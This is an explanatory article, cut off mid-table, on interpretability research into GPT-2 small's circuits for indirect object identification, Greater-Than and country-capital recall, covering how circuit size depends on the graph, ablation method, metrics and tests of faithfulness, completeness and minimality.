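# Circuits for Greater-Than, indirect object identification and country-capital recall in GPT-2: how they compare in size and spread

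## What a circuit is and what can be counted in it

GPT-2 small is a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside such a model produce which outputs, and much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a part of the model's computation, usually small, that still produces the model's behaviour on some task after researchers disable everything else.

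Consider three prompts:

- "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" should continue with a two-digit number above 41. Researchers call this task Greater-Than.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". This is indirect object identification, or IOI.
- "Albania, whose capital" should lead to "Tirana". This is country-capital recall.

GPT-2 small favours the right answer on all three kinds of prompt. Researchers measure how much of the model each kind needs by counting parts, so the result depends on what they treat as a part, how they switch parts off, and how much of the original performance they want to keep.

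### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a feed-forward network. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs, or 156 components, and these are the usual units in circuit research. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, while an MLP works on one position at a time.

The residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers at each token position, connects the components. It starts as an embedding of the token and its position. Every component takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

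Because each component only adds to the residual stream, a component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs. A head in layer 2 therefore feeds directly into an MLP in layer 10. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) draws an edge from each component to every later one, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges, a number that follows from the architecture.

Number the layers from 0 to 11. When the stream arrives at layer *l*, it holds the input embedding plus 13 outputs from each of the *l* layers it has passed, which is 1 + 13*l* terms. Over the whole model these come to

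$$\sum_{l=0}^{11}(1+13l)=12+13\cdot 66=870.$$

An attention head uses its input to compute a query and a key, which together determine how strongly one position attends to another, and a value, which determines what information moves. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) follows the usual convention of drawing a separate edge for each, so an earlier component has three edges into a later head. With twelve heads, each layer has 36 head inputs. An MLP has one input, but it comes after the heads in its layer and so receives 12 more terms than they do, 13 + 13*l* in all. The output receives every term.

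| Edges ending at | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 36 × 870 | 31,320 |
| MLPs | 13 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) | 1,014 |
| Output | 1 embedding + 156 components | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

This graph is still standard. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses the same 156 components and 32,491 edges. About 96% of the edges end at a head, and a link from one head to another can count as up to three edges, while a link from one MLP to another counts as one. Two circuits with the same number of components can therefore differ in their number of edges only because one relies more on heads.

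The same model can be drawn as different graphs. If every token position gets its own copy of each component, the IOI graph in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* grows to roughly 590,000 edges. Counting each position separately also changes percentages. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe their IOI circuit of 26 heads as 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position, although it includes 18% of the model's heads.

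### Switching parts off

Researchers test whether a part matters by replacing its activation (the vector it outputs on a given prompt) with something less informative and seeing how the model's output changes. This is called ablation, and there are several kinds.

The crudest way to ablate a component is to set its activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because it also removes the average activation, which later components rely on as a kind of constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, replacing an activation with its average over reference prompts. These had the same sentence templates as the IOI prompts but three unrelated names. Averaging over them preserves the information that a head is outputting some name but erases which name it is.

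The remaining version needs a pair of prompts. The clean input is an ordinary prompt for the task, and the corrupted input is the same prompt with a minimal change that calls for a different answer. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. For Greater-Than, they change the last two digits of the start year to 01, and for country-capital recall, they name another country. Ablating a part then means replacing its activation with the one it has on the corrupted input, which is called patching.

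In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer patching, citing the argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from any state it could reach. Hanna and colleagues also use patching but expect mean ablation to give similar results. This may not hold for IOI, where *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports scores that change with the ablation method.

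The twin prompt also determines which behavior the circuit explains. The prompts with 1741 and 1701 share a century and a sentence, and both call for a two-digit number. Parts that supply only this shared information can stay ablated without hurting performance, because their corrupted activations contain the same information. A Greater-Than circuit found this way therefore covers the comparison with 41 but leaves out most of what the model does to produce a sensible year.

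One can ablate a whole component or a single edge. For edges, Hanna and colleagues write the intervention as a rule for the input of each node *v*:

$$\text{input}(v)=\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\,i_e\, z_u+(1-i_e)\, z'_u\,\big].$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of node *u* in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge *e* belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the ordinary model on the clean prompt when every $i_e$ is 1, and the model on the corrupted prompt when every $i_e$ is 0. For a circuit of a few hundred edges, the vast majority of the activations come from the corrupted prompt, so the test is fairly strict.

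*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of patching determines what the experiment shows. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run shows whether the patched parts were necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run shows whether they were sufficient to restore it.

### Measuring performance

Work on these tasks uses two metrics. IOI and country-capital recall use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one particular wrong answer, such as "Mary" minus "John". This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for the full model on IOI, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

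Greater-Than has many right answers. Logits have no fixed zero point, so adding them up over several answers makes little sense. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, therefore use the probability difference. With YY for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit year *y*, it is

$$\sum_{y>\mathrm{YY}}p_y-\sum_{y\le \mathrm{YY}}p_y,$$

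which runs from −1 to 1. Why not use probabilities for everything? *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that most patching effects add up in logits, while probability is exponential in logits and so exaggerates effects near a threshold and flattens them elsewhere. The two kinds of metric can even highlight different places. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared them on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, probability assigned much more of the MLPs' effect to the last token of the subject than logit difference did. So a comparison of Greater-Than with the other two tasks is to some extent a comparison across instruments.

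### Faithful, complete, minimal

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's task performance that a circuit retains. Wang and colleagues took the plain gap between the model's average logit difference and the circuit's. It was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87%. Hanna and colleagues needed a score they could compare across tasks, and they corrected for what the model scores on corrupted input:

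$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

In this formula, *m* is the circuit's score, *b* is the full model's score on clean inputs, and *b′* is the full model's score on corrupted inputs, judged by the clean prompt's answer. The result is 0 if *m* equals *b′* and 1 if *m* equals *b*. They aimed for circuits with a result of at least 0.85. The baselines below are theirs, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

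| Task | Metric | Clean score *b* | Corrupted score *b′* | Score *m* at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | logit difference | 3.80 | 0.03 | 3.23 |
| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.62 |
| Country-capital | logit difference | 6.78 | −6.86 | 4.73 |

A Greater-Than circuit that scores 0.62 has a faithfulness of (0.62 + 0.46) / (0.81 + 0.46) = 1.08 / 1.27, or 0.85, although 0.62 is only about three quarters of the clean score of 0.81. The same faithfulness corresponds to 70% of the clean score for country-capital recall and 85% for IOI. These percentages differ because the model favors neither name on the corrupted IOI prompts but strongly favors a different capital on the corrupted country-capital prompts. A country-capital circuit that only brought the two capitals level would have a faithfulness of 0.50, while an IOI circuit that only brought the two names level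 would have roughly 0. Equal faithfulness on two tasks therefore does not imply equal competence, though the country-capital test is not easier overall, since the circuit has to overcome a strong preference for the wrong city.

Faithfulness also has a blind spot. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Then $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, and yet it is only half the story. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to catch such cases. Write *F* for average performance, *M* for the model, *C* for the circuit, and *C* \ *K* for the circuit with the set of parts *K* ablated. The circuit is complete if

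$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset *K* of the circuit. In the example, set *K* equal to $C_1$. The circuit now has nothing left and fails, the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds, and the gap exposes the omission. Checking every subset is hopeless in practice, since 26 heads already have about 67 million subsets, so they sampled some at random, removed whole groups of related heads, and searched greedily for the worst cases.

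Minimality guards against the opposite error of including parts that do nothing. A circuit is minimal if for every part *v* there is some set *K* of other parts in the circuit for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The set *K* is there because of redundancy. If the circuit is $C_1$ and $C_2$ together, removing one part of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is still working. Ablate $C_2$ first and the same removal destroys the behaviour. "Large" is a matter of choice: Wang and colleagues settled for at least 1% of the original logit difference.

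Requiring completeness as well as faithfulness can raise the count, because a complete circuit has to include backup parts that a merely faithful one can leave out. Hanna and colleagues expect many different circuits to reach a given faithfulness, but expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. They did not manage to test their own circuits for completeness, citing the computation required and the lack of a sensible way to choose the random ablations. Their edge counts are therefore the sizes of faithful circuits that may not be complete.

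### Tracing a circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by path patching, which measures the effect of one component (the sender) on another (the receiver) along direct paths only.

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its corrupted output. Hold every other head at its stored clean output, so that the change cannot travel by way of another head, and let the MLPs recompute.
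3. Record the receiver's input under this change.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time with the receiver's input set to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The researchers start with the final state of the residual stream as the receiver and test each head in turn as the sender. If patching a head changes the logit difference a lot, that head must act on the output directly. The queries, keys and values of these heads then become the new receivers, and the researchers work backwards to find the heads that feed into them. They average each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts and study what each head attends to along the way.

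This procedure treats MLPs as part of the path between heads and never as senders, so the resulting count of 26 contains only heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien treated MLPs as nodes in their search for the Greater-Than circuit. They patched the direct path from each of the 156 components to the output, found that several late MLPs mattered most, and continued backwards through those MLPs. MLP 10 can affect the output directly or through MLP 11, so when they searched for components that act through MLP 10, they patched both paths together. The head count for IOI and the component count for Greater-Than therefore measure somewhat different things.

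Path patching by hand takes a lot of labour and judgement. Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC, which also starts at the output. It ablates each edge in turn and measures how far the output distribution moves from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently before testing the next one. On Greater-Than, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. ACDC needs a lot of compute because it runs the model again for every edge it tests.

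### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those thousands of passes with calculus. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the effect of corrupting an edge as approximately linear. For an edge from *u* to *v* the score is

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are *u*'s outputs on the clean and the corrupted prompt, *s* is the clean prompt, and *L* is a loss, which can simply be the metric with its sign reversed. The gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ measures how fast the loss changes as *v*'s input changes. Multiplying it by the size of the change gives an estimate of the effect of patching the edge. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the scores for all 32,491 edges.

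EAP takes its gradient from the clean prompt alone, where the loss may be flat. For example, a component's activation might be a single number *a*, with a metric that equals *a* up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. If *a* is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the component matters. But the slope at *a* = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the component a score of zero. With KL divergence as the loss, this happens to every edge, because the divergence from the unpatched model is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero.

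Hanna and colleagues fixed this by averaging gradients along a straight line between the two inputs, an idea they took from the method of integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Here *z* and *z′* are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_v$ is the input of *v*, and *m* is now the number of steps. In the toy example, five steps give slopes at *a* = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Two of them are 1 and three are 0, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives an estimated effect of −0.8 on the metric, close to the true −1. The paper uses *m* = 5, which makes the method about five times as slow as EAP. The exact path seems not to matter much, since averaging the gradients at the two ends did about as well on five of the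 six main tasks.

Hanna and colleagues build the circuit from the edge scores greedily, because just taking the highest-scoring edges can leave fragments that connect to nothing. They start from the output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. Using absolute values keeps edges that work against the right answer, since these are also part of the model's behaviour. After adding *n* edges, they prune any node that has lost its connection to the input or the output. Then they run the model with every edge outside the circuit corrupted and compute the circuit's faithfulness. They repeat this at set sizes, from 30 edges up to 1,000, or 2,000 if nothing smaller is faithful. A reported size of 300 edges is therefore one of these set sizes, and the circuit may have slightly fewer edges after pruning.

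### Why the scores are approximate

Part of the error comes from the linear approximation. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the true effects of patching and found a weak relation (R² = 0.27). EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true effects, at above 0.8 on all six main tasks in GPT-2 small. Its typical error was hardly smaller than EAP's, but Hanna and colleagues attribute its advantage to ranking the few most important edges correctly. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error in this kind of estimate to nonlinearities downstream of the patched part. That would explain why corrections that account only for the patched part do not help.

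The other source of error is that edges interact, and exact measurement would not remove it. In the earlier model, either of two mechanisms is sufficient. If each depends on one edge, corrupting either edge alone changes nothing, so even a perfect one-at-a-time test scores both at zero and discards both, and the circuit fails. ACDC would discard the first edge, but corrupting the second would then do damage, so ACDC would keep it. Its circuit would be faithful but incomplete.

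The experiments partly support this. On IOI, circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6. On another task, naming a word's category, an EAP-IG circuit became fully faithful, but the circuits built from exact scores did not. Neither kind of score can guarantee the smallest circuit, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best-scoring connected subgraph exactly is computationally intractable. A published edge count is best taken as an upper bound, because a smaller circuit that also passes the test may exist.

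## Indirect object identification: a circuit of 26 attention heads

Wang and colleagues built their IOI circuit by hand and worked out a role for nearly every head in it, so we can see what kinds of heads make up the 26 and how many of them the behaviour needs. They made their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 English first names and with common words for places and objects. Each name and word is one token long, so prompts from the same template line up position by position.

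GPT-2 small assigns a higher logit to the right name than to the repeated one on 99.3% of these prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own IOI prompts. The gap may come from the scoring, since the 99.3% figure only requires "Mary" to score higher than "John". The right name gets an average probability of 0.49, so on some prompts a third word could well be the most likely prediction.

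### One sentence through the circuit

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One way to answer is to notice that "John" occurs twice and then choose the other name. The circuit does roughly this, and the work is spread over several token positions:

1. At "went", previous-token heads attend to the token just before, which is "John". They write information about it into the residual stream at "went".
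2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", which they can find because of what the previous-token heads wrote there. Both kinds of head register that the name is a repeat and where it stood before.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and bring this information forward. It changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to the first "John".
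4. Also at the final "to", name movers attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Induction heads normally continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, they raise the logit of B when A appears again, which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, their output instead provides information about a position, and Wang and colleagues did not establish in detail how that works.

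Two more classes of heads act at the final "to". Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers contribute little until the ordinary name movers are removed. The table lists all 26 heads. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Main behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | attends to the token before |
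| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attends to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attends to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | copies "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lowers the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | partly replaces missing name movers |

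Wang and colleagues gave different totals in different versions of their paper. They wrote of 28 heads in 7 classes in the abstract of a 2022 workshop version, and of 28 heads again in the ICLR 2023 abstract. The total in the preprint's abstract is 26, which matches the number of heads listed in the preprint.

### Evidence for the steps

The researchers started from the output, patching the direct path from each head to the final residual stream. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out because patching them lowered the logit difference. To test whether these heads copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and sent it through each head's weights as if the head attended only to that name. The copy score is how often the name was then among the five tokens with the highest logits. It was above 95% for all three heads.

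The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so something else must direct their attention. Path patching into their queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

On average, the S-inhibition heads give 51% of their attention to the second "John". They could be passing on which name was repeated (a token signal) or where that name first appeared (a position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two by running the model on the original prompt but replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those the same heads produce on an altered sentence. In one such sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but it first appears where "Mary" does in the original. The table gives the resulting logit differences, with "Mary" as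 the right answer throughout.

| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | original | original | 3.55 |
| Random names, same order | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| "When John and Mary …, Mary gave" | inverted | original | 1.77 |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave" | original | inverted | −0.99 |
| Random names, order of the first two swapped | unrelated | inverted | −1.96 |
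| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

A wrong position signal is enough to make the model prefer "John", while a wrong token signal only weakens its preference for "Mary". The numbers fit a simple sum quite well:

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position has more than twice the weight of the name itself. The position seems to be relative, because the logit difference hardly changed (from 3.56 to 3.57) when the patched outputs came from sentences with a longer beginning but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Much of the circuit therefore handles a kind of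 pointer to the first "John".

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal reduced performance at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place reduced it less than 8% as much. The token signal must therefore come mostly from elsewhere, presumably from the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads attend to directly.

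Most of these early heads behave the same way outside IOI. Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three strongest duplicate-token heads.

The evidence is weaker for three heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. The paper's main text leaves them out and describes only the other 23. The researchers found them in a separate search for heads that influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, and call them "fuzzy" members of their classes. Head 5.8, for example, gives "went" less than a tenth of its attention. Head 0.10 attends to earlier occurrences of a repeated name in ordinary text, but the random-token test for duplicates did not detect it.

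If the model finds the answer by detecting a duplicate, it should do worse when both names are duplicates. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the sentence about the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. As a control, they put "John" in the extra sentence instead. The logit difference was then 3.64 and the error rate 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the drop in performance.

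The result supports the account but also shows that it is incomplete. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarises the circuit's algorithm as finding all the names, removing the duplicated ones and outputting the name that remains. On the new prompts, that procedure would remove both names, yet the model still preferred the correct one more than three quarters of the time.

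### Heads that work against the answer

The first patching experiment also identified heads 10.7 and 11.10, but patching them raised the logit difference, which suggests that they normally work against the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain this by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. If earlier layers already predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing this leaves more probability for "war". The researchers removed everything from the head's output except this mechanism and kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

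Copying usually needs some restraint, but in IOI the correct answer is a name copied from the sentence. The head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers promote it, so its role in the IOI circuit is a side effect of a more general function. When Wang and colleagues removed both negative heads from their circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. Leaving out parts can therefore make a circuit better at the task but less like the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. That circuit has one negative head, which attends only to the repeated name and so helps the model give the right answer.

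### Backup heads and redundancy

Every class in the circuit has several members, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any heads. They ablated all three name movers together and expected a large drop in the logit difference, but it fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their behaviour to compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair.

To identify the backup heads, the researchers repeated the path patching with the name movers removed. They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of these, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, look much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The researchers say the exact choice of backup heads makes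 little difference to how the circuit behaves.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, from a lower starting value of 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. That would leave about 1.7, or two thirds of the starting value, so the backup heads can't fully explain why so much of the logit difference remains.

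The negative heads supply part of the rest. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they push against it less. McDougall and colleagues added up how much each later head's contribution changed after the removal, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. In the original experiment, head 10.7 switched from suppressing the right name to promoting it.

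It is unclear why the model has these reserves. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McDougall and colleagues present evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so at least that form of self-repair doesn't seem to depend on dropout.

Redundancy of this kind makes a circuit's size hard to measure. Gong and colleagues prove that scoring heads one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant head. To measure how much this matters for IOI, they ranked the heads with several methods and calculated how often a documented backup head ranked above a head that isn't a documented backup. Random ranking would score 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.581, and the best method that uses only the intact model scored 0.665. Their own method, which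 compares each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers, scored 0.941.

They also removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage to the model. The score then fell to about 0.40, so the backup heads respond to the loss of these particular name movers, not just to any disturbance. An automatic method that never removes the name movers is therefore likely to miss backup heads that Wang and colleagues counted.

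### How well the circuit passes its tests

The circuit's score of 87% belongs to one particular test. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, treated whole heads as the units, and kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports what happens when these choices change:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads gives substantially higher scores. With the circuit's own edges and token positions, the median is well over 100%, which means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does.
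- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, gives lower scores.
- Activations from a single three-name prompt, in place of an average, also tend to give lower scores. If averages are used, the score rises with the number of prompts in the average.
- Faithfulness is higher when the repeated name comes first in the sentence ("John and Mary …, John") than when it comes second.

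The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Scores vary widely between prompts, with the middle half spread over as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model well on average but rather poorly on many individual prompts. An equally sensible test might have given a figure other than 87%, and the researchers might then have stopped at a different number of heads.

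Completeness is harder to satisfy. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. The greedy search sampled ten of the circuit's remaining heads at each step and removed the one that seemed to increase the gap most. It found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these sets consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets cut across classes, they reveal little about what the circuit is missing.

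The test for minimality went better. All 26 heads passed the 1% threshold, though the size of their effects varies a lot. Ablating the duplicate-token head 0.1 after the other two heads of its class lowers the circuit's logit difference by 1.30, or 37% of the model's original value. Ablating either of the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 lowers it by only 0.04, or 1%, even after the name movers and negative heads have been ablated. Three more backup heads (9.7, 10.1 and 10.2) stay below 5%. A 5% threshold would therefore have cut the circuit to 21 heads, at least with the sets of heads Wang and colleagues used for the test.

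### Half the heads are about as faithful

For comparison, Wang and colleagues assembled a naive circuit with 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate-token heads and both previous-token heads. It leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three fuzzy heads.

The smaller circuit's average logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's is off by 0.46. The researchers call the two circuits comparable, but the smaller one is closer on this measure. Leaving out the negative heads probably helps, because they counteract the ordinary name movers. If faithfulness were the only requirement, the IOI circuit would have at most 13 of the model's 144 heads, or about 9%.

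About half of the 26 heads are enough for faithfulness, and the other 13 are there for completeness. If the name movers are removed from the naive circuit, no head is left to copy "Mary", whereas the full model still has its backups. Removing heads at random or by whole class showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, and the full circuit did much better on both tests. But the greedy search, which looks for the worst cases, found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so even the 26-head circuit is not fully complete.

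Gong and colleagues tested completeness by removing the three name movers and comparing how much the circuit and the model each lost. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backup heads and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the eight heads ranked highest by their own method to the circuit without backups reduced the gap to 0.24, while with eight random heads it was 0.50. Another selection of eight reduced it to 0.18, although removing those heads affected the model quite differently from removing the documented backups. Backup heads clearly belong in a complete circuit, but several different sets of eight can reduce the gap in this test.

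### The MLPs

Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because IOI depends on moving a name from one place in the sentence to another, which MLPs cannot do. They left all 12 MLPs running throughout their tests of the circuit, so the 87% is the performance of 26 heads plus every MLP in the model.

The researchers also ran a few separate ablations of MLPs. Removing the layer 0 MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred "John". Removing any one of the other eleven had little effect, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, about as bad as removing the layer 0 MLP.

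The first MLP may be less specific to IOI than this suggests. It acts on each token before most heads run, and McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's effective embedding in their analysis of head 10.7. If that is right, removing the MLP damages the model's representation of the names and would hurt performance on almost any task.

The results for the later eleven MLPs are harder to interpret. Self-repair might hide the effect of removing them one at a time, or each might make a small contribution that matters only when added to the others. Replacing eleven layers at once might also change the later heads' inputs so much that the heads stop working properly, whatever the MLPs contribute to IOI. These experiments don't show which MLPs the circuit needs.

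Estimates of the circuit's size therefore vary widely. Counting only heads gives 26 out of 144, or 18%. Including the 12 MLPs, which were also running, gives 38 out of 156 components, or 24%. The smallest circuit consistent with the same evidence has 13 heads and an unknown number of MLPs.

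## Greater-Than: a few heads find the year and four MLPs compare it

The IOI experiments did not show what the MLPs contribute. In Greater-Than, the model has to move the start year to the final position, much as it moves a name in IOI. But the start year is a wrong answer, so the model must also turn "32" into a preference for "33" and later years. Hanna et al. (2023) concluded that the MLPs compare the years.

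### The prompts and the model's score

The prompts follow the pattern "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The researchers used 120 nouns for things with a duration, such as "dynasty", "pilgrimage" and "siege".

GPT-2's tokeniser limits which years the prompts can use. It splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps frequent years whole, including multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century. In ordinary text, 1700 is never split into "17" and "00", so it would be unfair to expect the model to answer "00". The researchers left out all single-token years. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining years of each century as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. The last two digits of the start year, YY, therefore run from 02 to 98.

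On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small's most likely continuation was always valid, and its probability difference averaged 81.7%. Since the probabilities cannot total more than 100%, the model gave valid years at least 81.7% on average and invalid years at most about 9%.

A high probability difference doesn't prove that the model compares anything, since a model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it:

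$$p_{\mathrm{YY}+1}-p_{\mathrm{YY}-1}.$$

A model that always answered "99" would score zero on this measure for nearly every start year. GPT-2 small averaged 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2%. Its probabilities jump right after the start year and drop 15 to 20 years later. The researchers suspect that the model has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last, so its answers depend on more than comparing years.

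The corrupted prompts have a start year ending in 01, so a component that normally makes the years after 32 more likely will instead make the years after 01 more likely, including the 31 wrong answers from 02 to 32. This error is easy to see for start years late in the century but harder to see for early ones. For a war that began in 1702, the clean and corrupted prompts have almost the same correct answers.

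### Tracing the start year

The search began with the direct paths to the output, on a smaller set of 490 prompts. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. But an MLP at the final position has no direct access to the earlier token "32", so some heads have to move information about it to that position.

The researchers traced the circuit backwards and found that MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLP 10 depends on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depends on six heads in layers 5 to 8. At the final position, the circuit's heads attend to the last two digits of the start year.

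| Component | Main inputs | Output at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 | token for YY | information about YY |
| Head 9.1 | token for YY | information about YY, for MLP 9 and the output |
| MLP 8 | the six heads above | a signal mainly for later MLPs |
| MLP 9 | MLP 8, head 9.1 | raises years after YY |
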